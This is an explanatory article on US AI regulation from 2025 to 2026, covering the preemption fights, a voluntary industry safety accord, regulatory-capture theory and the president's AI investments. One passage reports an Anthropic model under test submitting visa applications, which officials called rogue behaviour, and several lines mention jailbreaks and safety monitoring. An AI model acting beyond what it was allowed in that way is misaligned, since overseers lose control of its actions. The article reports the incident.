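# Political incentives against AI regulation: leaders' AI investments, industry influence and public opinion

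## What has the US government decided about regulating AI since 2025?

Political incentives against AI regulation are the financial and electoral reasons people in government may have not to impose binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) companies. An official may own shares in those companies, or a party may depend on their donations or on the economic growth their spending brings. Owning shares creates a conflict of interest, where a private interest could affect a public decision, whether or not it does. Companies also lobby, which means paying people to contact officials directly to influence laws or rules. Lobbyists in the US and the EU report this work in public filings.

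The United States is the best-documented case because most of the leading AI companies are American and its senior officials must publish their investments. President Donald Trump and his family have money in AI and data centres. Since January 2025 he has mostly pursued deregulation, which means removing, weakening, delaying or blocking binding rules, including rules not yet adopted.

### Who can regulate AI in the United States

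Congress has the widest power to regulate AI but has used it narrowly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated images, without their consent. No federal statute sets safety requirements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Federal agencies write and enforce rules under statutes passed by Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that deceives its customers, whether or not it uses AI to do so, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports. No agency has a general power to approve AI models before their release.

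The president acts mainly by executive order, a written instruction that executive branch agencies must follow. An order binds private companies only if a statute already lets the president or an agency tell them what to do. The next president can revoke the order without Congress.

Much of the binding law on AI has come from the states. A California statute of September 2025, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The federal government can stop such laws through preemption, which is when a federal law or order prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, because the Constitution ranks federal statutes above state law. A president acting by order alone needs authority from an existing statute or the Constitution, and a court may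 rule that neither provides it.

### The reversal of January 2025 and the fight over state laws

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Its strongest provision used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended this requirement. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which placed no requirements on companies. He told agencies to identify any actions they had taken under Biden's order that hindered American dominance in AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

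In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The Senate was considering the bill under special budget rules that allow only provisions affecting federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who championed the ban, rewrote it as a condition on broadband grants. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing the ban. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' likenesses, but Blackburn soon withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

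Opposition to the ban was weaker than that count suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the ban after the compromise collapsed, but he kept arguing for federal preemption. The vote did not change the law, so states remained free to regulate AI.

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had asked for. It lists more than ninety recommended federal actions, none of them binding until an agency acts on it. The plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and that the FTC review investigations begun under Biden in case they burdened AI innovation. It also recommended some oversight, including having government scientists test frontier models for national-security risks.

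The executive order on data centres that Trump signed the same day has more force, at least inside the government. It requires federal agencies to speed up environmental review and permits for large projects, such as those with at least $500 million in committed investment or a need for more than 100 megawatts of new power. Agencies must also look for federal land where these projects could be built. The order does not cover AI models, and local governments still control zoning.

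After failing to get preemption through Congress, the administration turned to litigation. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that a state is regulating commerce beyond its own borders. He also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband funding. Trump argued that differing state laws make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and that some would push developers to build ideological bias into their models.

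The December order did not cancel any state law. It gives instructions to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and a few other agencies. A company that operates in California must still obey California's AI laws unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

### Proposals and orders in the first half of 2026

Trump had also requested draft federal legislation in his December order, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations. It asked lawmakers to preempt state laws that place undue burdens on AI, to keep states from regulating how companies develop models, and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. States would keep their general laws against fraud and to protect children, as well as their authority over where data centres are built and how their own governments use AI. That month, Blackburn also released draft legislation that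 combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI developers, but neither her draft nor the recommendations had legal force.

The next executive order, in June 2026, dealt with AI models themselves. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme under which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could give national-security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

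The administration used binding powers against one developer, Anthropic. Ma (2026) reports in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force'* that the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of the company's most advanced models, and that the Defense Department tried to blacklist it by labelling it a supply-chain risk. A judge later ruled that the label was illegal. As of the summer of 2026, however, the administration had avoided any general rule that would apply to every frontier developer.

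### September 2026: a call to slow down, and the president's answer

By then, people inside the companies were pressing for such a rule, or at least for a slower pace. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 1,134 employees of AI labs urged the government, in an open letter, to create ways of controlling how fast AI advances. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

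On 12 September, according to Ma (Stanciuc says 11 September), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company and its rivals must slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. He also wanted an antitrust waiver from Washington so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the call, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from it.

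The request for a waiver had a practical basis, because rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. On 18 September, subscribers to AI services sued on that theory in a federal court in California, claiming that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

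Trump declined the slowdown. On 13 September, he told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there. The next day, he claimed that the industry was already regulated and that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

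Trump's fullest statement came on 19 September, in a post on his social network, Truth Social. Ma reports that he compared the calls for a slowdown to politically driven "hoaxes" and promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He predicted that AI might one day make up as much as 25% of US economic output. He pointed to the existing criminal and civil justice system as the way to deal with bad behaviour, and announced that he was forming an "AI Force" to keep watch, as he had formed the Space Force in his first term.

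Ten days later, on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed an agreement that The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, also met Trump that day, but Amazon is not among the six companies.

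The accord contains four voluntary steps. Each company is to build robust internal controls, form an internal team to monitor model safety, let an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the internal and external auditors' findings. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal offence or penalty, and no regulator has the job of enforcing it. The FTC might conceivably treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as it has with companies' privacy policies, but it would have to bring a case under existing deception law.

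The administration presented the lack of binding rules as a choice. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Before the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology bigger than the industrial revolution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*, also report that he described AI as a race with China that has a winner, a loser and no second place. The two countries had agreed the week before to open a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump made clear that he wanted little further cooperation because the United States was in the lead. Amodei said at the same event that the technology carried "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

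Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence", the term that is to replace "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must use the new term in official communications and other non-statutory documents, but the order does not change companies' obligations.

### What became of the AI Force and the accord

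On 4 October Trump announced the AI Force under a new name, the Super Intelligence Force, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. It is a committee, unlike the Space Force, which is a branch of the armed forces that Congress created by statute. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) gives the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service. The four, who all already held government posts, report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

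The task force's first action was sterner than the accord. After a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, the task force responded by telling AI companies to report any such rogue behaviour and fix it at once. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force's leaders warned that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Companies that sell to the government or need its export licences have reason to heed such a warning, but it does not create a legal duty, which would require a statute or an agency rule made under one.

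The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI and crypto czar, was co-chairing the council by then.

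Michael took on the job of building a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were to run a working group on the accord. Nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

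The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary. They also set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had reached a judgement on its models.

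## What is regulatory capture, and how could it be shown?

Regulatory capture is a lasting shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, caused by that industry's own action. Calling a policy captured is therefore a claim about its cause as well as its effects. For example, the September accord placed no binding duties on the six companies that signed it. One would expect this if the AI industry had captured its regulators, but also if officials had decided for themselves that binding rules would do more harm than good.

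### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why a policy often survives in a democracy even when it costs the many more than it gains the few. In an invented example, a government chooses a weak AI rule over a strict one. The weak rule is worth $10 billion to an industry of five firms and costs everyone else $12 billion. Each firm gains $2 billion on average, enough to pay for many lawyers. Each of some 340 million Americans loses about $35, which hardly justifies the time needed to read the rule. Anyone who campaigned against it would spend their own time and money but share the benefit with the whole country, so most people leave it to others.

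George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. A party needs votes and resources to win elections, and an industry can help with both. Voters who lose a little from each of many policies rarely punish a party for any one of them.

Stigler's opening example was the quota on oil imports, which by his figures cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been equally attractive to the industry. He thought refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new company that entered the business. From this he hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of rivals.

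Stigler's evidence was suggestive but thin. In the early 1930s, states tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where railways made mostly short hauls, the business in which trucks competed best. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. He conceded that his results on the licensing of barbers, lawyers and other occupations were "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

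Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, proposed a less absolute version of the theory in 1976. In his model, an official gains support from an industry as its profits rise and loses support from consumers as prices rise. The first increases in profit gain the official much more support than they lose, but later ones gain less and lose more, so the official settles on a price between the competitive price and the monopoly price. The industry gets part of what it wants, and it gets less if consumers begin to pay attention.

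Stigler and Peltzman had little to say about what a regulator does not know. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, put that at the centre. Their model has a firm, an agency that oversees it, and Congress, which sets the payments to both:

1. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. Congress does not.
2. The agency investigates and sometimes finds out. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and report that it learned nothing.
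3. If Congress hears nothing, it must offer terms that would keep even a high-cost firm in business. A firm whose costs are really low pockets the difference.
4. That firm can therefore afford to reward the agency for its silence, for instance with the prospect of jobs later.

Congress's best defence in the model is to tie the firm's profit less closely to its costs. The firm then gains less when the agency hides information from Congress, but it also has less reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group's power depends on what it wants from the agency, as well as on how much it is willing to pay. A group has more influence when it wants the agency to keep information from Congress than when it wants the agency to pass it on. They assumed that Congress serves the general welfare, which they admitted was an oversimplification.

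AI developers have an information advantage over officials. They know how their models behaved in internal tests, while officials mostly know what the developers report or what a limited number of outside testers can find.

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* distinguished a broad sense of regulatory capture, in which special interests sway any kind of government intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated firms manipulate the agencies meant to control them. There was far more theory than evidence at the time, and he called the evidence on capture's causes and consequences "scarce". Moss and Carpenter judged that this was still broadly true in their conclusion to a 2014 book on the subject.

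### Money, information and outlook

Industries can influence regulators without bribing them. Laffont and Tirole thought bribes feasible but uncommon, and placed more emphasis on the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industries those posts oversee. They also listed friendships, campaign contributions to the politicians who supervise an agency, and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. Firms can threaten a lawsuit or a political fight, which may make even an official who wants to serve the public back down.

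Groups can also gain control over the writing of rules by overloading an agency with information, which Wagner (2010) calls "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. Her main examples are US pollution and toxics rules. The law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives but doesn't limit how long comments can be. A company with scientists and lawyers on staff can keep sending studies, memoranda and petitions. Public-interest groups run out of money or expertise and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from industry.

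Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a definition of capture based on an industry's intentions.

Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, argues that regulators of a very complex industry may have to rely on it for expertise, so their decisions can look friendly to the industry even when the regulators are pursuing the public interest. The public, he argues, may still be better off than under a ban or no rule at all. AI is at least as technical as the industries Wagner and McCarty had in mind, so both accounts could apply to it.

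A regulator can also come to share an industry's outlook without being offered anything. James Kwak, a legal scholar, calls this cultural capture, and developed the idea to explain why US officials went along with financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, summarises his three mechanisms. Regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people in their social networks.

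Cultural capture is hard to tell apart from sincere belief. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part of his work was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology". An official who came from venture capital may oppose licences for AI models because the founders he respects oppose them, or because he weighed the arguments and reached the same view. His decision would look the same either way, and he might not know which reason led to it.

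### Keeping rivals out, or keeping rules away

The industries Stigler described wanted regulation because it protected them from competitors, but much business lobbying today aims to prevent or weaken rules. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls this corrosive capture if it makes regulation less strict or less costly to firms than the public interest would recommend, and if it meets the book's other conditions for capture. Carpenter and Moss suspect that this kind is now more common. One reason is that lower costs help nearly every firm in an industry, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others, so the industry will find it easier to unite behind deregulation.

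Preemption can serve this purpose. Carpenter and Moss describe it as a favourite deregulatory tool of officials under George W. Bush, and note that in the 1990s and early 2000s two federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders. The Trump administration's attempt to override state AI laws takes the same form, but it may have a different cause, since there are ordinary reasons to prefer one national rule to fifty.

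Each direction of capture has given someone in the AI debate a line of attack.

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. He also said new rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects. Critics saw the licensing proposal as a barrier to entry. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and other heads of leading labs of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Meta had its own interest in the matter, because it released its models for anyone to download and licensing might have made that harder.

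In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said that the company preferred a single national standard, and that the California law it had supported exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million from most of its requirements.

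The exemption is a fairly good answer to the claim that the California law shuts out newcomers, but it would be a weaker defence of rules that rely only on how powerful a model is. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the frontier moves fast, so a threshold fixed at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball later helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan.

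Academic critics of AI legislation make a more general version of the argument. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Olson and Stigler and predicts that Google, Facebook and companies like them would shape any rules written specially for their technology. He would rely mostly on general law, such as fraud and liability for harm. Useful rules can also give large companies an advantage. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later pointed out that large drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small ones, and that the bank-safety rules of 2010 led many small banks to close.

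Opponents of deregulation see capture in the other direction. When the White House published its Action Plan, dozens of labour, consumer and civil-rights groups signed a rival statement, the *People's AI Action Plan*, which accused the administration of letting technology and oil lobbyists write the rules. The administration justified lighter regulation by citing competition with China.

Both charges could be partly right, since different companies want different things, but together they cover nearly every possible policy. A strict rule can protect incumbents and a weak one can save them money, so somebody in the industry will gain either way. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warns that anyone who looks for winners from a regulation is "virtually certain to succeed".

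The right remedy depends on the direction of capture. Stigler's followers often concluded that captured rules should be abolished, but that seems ill-suited to corrosive capture, in which industry wants weaker regulation. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits but leaves the public better off than with no rule, from strong capture, which makes the rule worse than nothing. Suppose a rule would bring a net benefit of $12 billion. If industry influence costs the public $5 billion of that, the rule needs repair, but if it costs $15 billion, the public would do better to scrap the rule or start again.

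### A price for policy

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman worked out how an industry might buy a policy in *Protection for Sale* (1994), a paper about tariffs. In their model, each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute under each policy the government might choose. The government then picks the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

C + aW

C is the total of contributions. W is public welfare, the sum of everyone's gains and losses, including the industry's. The weight a is how much the government values a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If a is zero, the government sets policy to suit whoever contributes most. The larger a is, the more an industry must contribute to get a policy that reduces public welfare.

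In the invented case, the weak rule gains the industry $10 billion and costs everyone else $12 billion, so W falls by $2 billion. The government counts that as a loss of 2a billion dollars and will want at least that much in contributions. The industry will pay no more than the $10 billion it stands to gain, so a deal is possible only if a is below 5. The minimum contribution the government would accept is $2 billion at a = 1 and $8 billion at a = 4. At a = 6 it is $12 billion, which is more than the industry would pay, so the strict rule stays in place.

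Grossman and Helpman did not model a leader who owns shares in the industry, but this is easy to add. Suppose the leader personally receives a fraction s of the industry's gain, and values a dollar of his own as much as a dollar of contributions. He then prefers the weak rule whenever C + 10s is greater than 2a. The limit on a is still 5, because his gain is already part of the industry's $10 billion. But the other owners have to contribute less, and nothing at all if s is greater than a/5.

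For most shareholders, s is tiny. A $5 million holding in a $5 trillion company is one-millionth of it. Even if that company took the industry's entire $10 billion gain, the leader would receive only $10,000, compared with a price of $2 billion at a = 1. A decision that raised the company's value by $1 trillion would bring him $1 million, but the public would usually have much more at stake in it too.

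A large share of a small firm is different, especially when the decision affects only that firm. Suppose the leader owns 20% of a data-centre developer that needs a permit. The permit gains the firm $500 million and costs everyone else $510 million. Public welfare falls by only $10 million, while the leader gains $100 million. He would grant the permit even with no contributions, as long as a was below 10. On this reasoning, researchers looking for the influence of personal holdings should start with narrow decisions, such as permits, contracts and export licences, where an official owns a large part of the business that benefits.

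The leader could still have a stronger motive than the arithmetic implies. He may value his own money more than campaign funds, or care about many holdings that rise and fall with the same industry. The model can include both, but someone would have to find out how much weight he gives them.

Economists who have estimated a from real policy have found high values. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999), using US trade barriers from 1983, found that the government put about 98% of the weight on welfare and 2% on contributions, or an a of roughly 50 or more. Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay (2000) estimated it in the thousands. At a = 50, the weak AI rule would cost the industry at least $100 billion in contributions.

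This is puzzling because a government that values public welfare so highly should rarely protect an industry at the public's expense, and should demand very large contributions when it does. Yet governments do protect industries, and the contributions that companies report are small compared with the value of the policies they seek. One possible explanation is that opposing lobbies cancel each other out. Another is that politicians are rewarded in other ways, such as with jobs in their districts. Estimates from tariffs may also be a poor guide to technology policy. The most relevant explanation for AI is that companies can influence a government without paying it. An official who has come to believe that a weak rule serves the public will choose it without receiving any contribution, however much weight he gives to public welfare.

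### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss set a standard for anyone who claims that capture has occurred. The person making the claim should:

- define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

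They wrote this partly to rebut Stigler, who held that a law's true purpose should be deduced from its effects. A motive isn't enough to show capture either, because most industries have a motive to shape the rules that govern them in their own favor, and many fail.

The public interest is unusually hard to define for AI. Someone who expects severe accidents and someone who mainly fears losing to China would reach opposite judgments of the same executive order. An article in ProMarket proposes legislative intent as one feasible benchmark, since courts already check whether an agency's decisions follow the statute behind them. But there is no federal statute on frontier safety, the central question in AI policy, so the benchmark can't be applied there.

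Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed duties from developers, but whether it met the second condition, by moving policy away from the public interest, depends on how that interest is defined. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation with voters' approval is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency acting on its own, because the agency may be drifting from what the legislature asked of it. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, which is some evidence against capture but not conclusive, since an industry can help write a campaign promise.

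Evidence for the third condition might include a company's draft wording that appears in an official text, or records of what its lobbyists asked for and when. Even a frank document can be misread. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a body gets, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it records one interested party's prediction and is not direct evidence of the commission's later decisions.

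A match between a policy and an industry's wishes is even weaker evidence of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which spared existing stations new competition. Later writers treated this as a classic case of capture, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence that the broadcasters had exerted improper influence. The broadcasters had little need to, since listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision to keep costs down and protect the quality of reception.

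An agency can also please an industry because elected politicians told it to. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore-drilling regulator that became a standard example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. He found that the industry influenced the agency, but that voters and legislators had also pushed it in the same direction and given it potentially incompatible aims.

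AI developers disagree about slowing down, so it is unclear whose wishes to compare with the policy. When Trump refused a slowdown in September 2026, he went against what the heads of four leading developers had said in public and was closer to Meta's position. Anyone claiming capture would have to name the companies involved and check their public statements against what their lobbyists requested.

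Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, since companies rarely disclose their efforts to turn policy against the public. A looser test would presume capture whenever an agency keeps adopting proposals from the firms it oversees, and require the agency to rebut that presumption. This might catch more real cases, but it would put many agencies in the position of the Radio Commission. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard because they thought false diagnoses were more common than missed cases.

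Their third condition also excludes one kind of self-interest from the definition. A leader who weakened a rule purely to raise the value of shares he already owned would have acted on a conflict of interest, but he would not have been captured, because the industry would have done nothing. To show that he acted on the conflict, an investigator would need to know what he owned, how much the decision was worth to him, and whether he decided differently when he had nothing to gain.

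## What AI investments do the US president and his family hold?

President Trump owns shares worth tens of millions of dollars in AI and data-centre companies. These shares are a small part of his wealth and a tiny fraction of each company. His sons have larger stakes in smaller businesses, several of which depend more heavily on government decisions.

The public learns about the president's shares from financial disclosures, reports in which US officials list their assets and trades in ranges of value rather than exact sums. For example, one holding might be listed at $1 million to $5 million and another at $5 million to $25 million. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives a total of between $6 million and $30 million. Trump files an annual report of what he owned at the end of the year, and further reports on his trades during the year.

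### Shares in data-centre companies

The most detailed count of Trump's data-centre shares comes from Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group that has sued him several times. In *As Trump promotes data centers, he holds millions in data center stock* (2026), CREW valued his holdings in eleven companies at $2.9 million to $9.5 million at the end of 2025, up from $86,000 to $415,000 a year earlier. The lowest estimate for 2025 is about seven times the highest for 2024. His brokers have made 292 trades in the eleven companies since he returned to office.

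Equinix and Digital Realty rent out space in data centres, and CoreWeave and Nebius rent out computing power. Vertiv, Supermicro, Arista Networks, Marvell and Credo sell equipment or chips. The other two own data centres, but Iron Mountain earns most of its money from storing records, and American Tower earns most of its money from renting out mobile-phone masts.

CREW left out Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, which own or rent much of the world's AI computing capacity, because they make up so much of the US economy. CREW says including them would add tens of millions of dollars. The count also omits Nvidia and most other chipmakers. The count is therefore a poor measure of Trump's total investment in AI, but it does show that his accounts moved into the data-centre business during his first year back in office.

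A Washington Post investigation of 20 September 2026 covered a wider set of companies, as summarised in Herald Economy's *AI 속도조절은 ‘안돼’라더니…트럼프 父子, 반도체·데이터센터에 거액 베팅* (2026). The investigation found that Trump had disclosed about 30,000 trades since returning to office, including some in Dell, the memory-chip maker Micron and GE Vernova, which makes power-plant turbines. His accounts had also recently bought Broadcom, Texas Instruments, Credo and Supermicro, whose share prices had fallen as calls for an AI slowdown spread.

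### The Nvidia stake

Trump's largest known AI holding is in Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train their models. Journalists have published several figures for this holding, not all of which measure the same thing. The Washington Post estimated the value of his shares, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s Nvidia stake ballooned to as much as US$62m* (2026). CNBC also counted his trades, as reported in The Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026). The New York Times added up his purchases, including Nvidia debt, according to International Business Times' *Trump's Nvidia Connections Run Deeper Than Stock Holdings* (2026).

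| What the figure measures | Amount | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held at the end of 2024 | $615,000 to $1.3 million | Washington Post, in The Straits Times |
| Shares held at the end of 2025 | $12.5 million to $58 million | CNBC, in The Dispute Index |
| Shares held at the end of August 2026 | $13 million to $62 million | Washington Post, in The Straits Times |
| At least 103 purchases and sales since January 2025 | $27 million to $97.5 million | CNBC, in The Dispute Index |
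| At least 80 purchases of shares and debt since January 2025 | Up to $80.5 million | New York Times, in International Business Times |

Only the first three rows show what he owned. A manager who buys $1 million of shares, sells them and buys them again has bought $2 million of shares but holds only $1 million.

Most of the increase must have come from buying more shares. Nvidia was worth about $3.3 trillion at the end of 2024 and, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026), $5.8 trillion in early October 2026. Without purchases, Trump's holding would have less than doubled, but it grew at least tenfold. The buying seems to have happened mainly in 2025, because the ranges for the end of that year and for August 2026 are nearly the same.

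If Nvidia's share price rises by 10%, a holding of $13 million to $62 million gains $1.3 million to $6.2 million. Forbes estimated Trump's wealth at $7.3 billion in September 2025, so that gain would increase it by less than 0.1%. Even if the share price doubled, his wealth would grow by less than 1%. Political Wire's *Trump Family’s Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026) quotes the New York Times, which called the stake "a fraction of his vast holdings".

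Trump owns about 2 to 11 millionths of Nvidia, so a policy that added $1 trillion to the company's value would earn him roughly $2 million to $11 million. Such a policy would probably raise the value of his other technology shares too, making his total gain larger, but nobody can calculate that total precisely from the disclosures.

A single event can also move Nvidia's share price a long way. Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive on 12 November 2026, amid a national-security investigation, and the shares fell. Trump publicly urged the board to take Huang back. It did so on 23 November, and Trump told CNBC that day that he had "convinced" its members. The shares closed up more than 30%, recovering nearly all their losses since the resignation.

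The Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group led by the former ethics official Norm Eisen, wrote in *New Report* (2026) that the surge let Trump "personally pocket up to $15 million". Eisen also alleged an appearance of market manipulation and possible insider trading. A $15 million gain would require a holding of about $45 million the day before the surge, near the upper end of what Trump may have owned. The gain was also on paper, and it mostly reversed a loss from the previous eleven days. The White House rejected the charge of a conflict of interest, and no court or official body has found that Trump broke the law.

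### From American Data Centers to American Bitcoin

The family's businesses are harder to value than Nvidia shares because many are private. Democracy Defenders Fund's *The Family Legacy* (2026) lists dozens of these businesses, including drone makers and a yerba mate brand. Few are AI companies, but several could gain from AI's growth.

One of the family's investments began as a plan to build data centres for AI and other uses. In February 2025 Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump joined the advisory board of Dominari Holdings, a small listed financial company with offices in Trump Tower, and received shares in it. Dominari then announced American Data Centers, a start-up backed by the brothers and American Ventures, an investment vehicle connected to Dominari.

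The plan changed within about six weeks. Hut 8, which runs data centres and bitcoin mines, contributed most of its mining machines in return for 80% of the start-up, which became American Bitcoin. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, describes it as primarily the two brothers' project. American Bitcoin listed on the stock market in September 2025, when Eric Trump, its chief strategy officer, owned about 7.5%.

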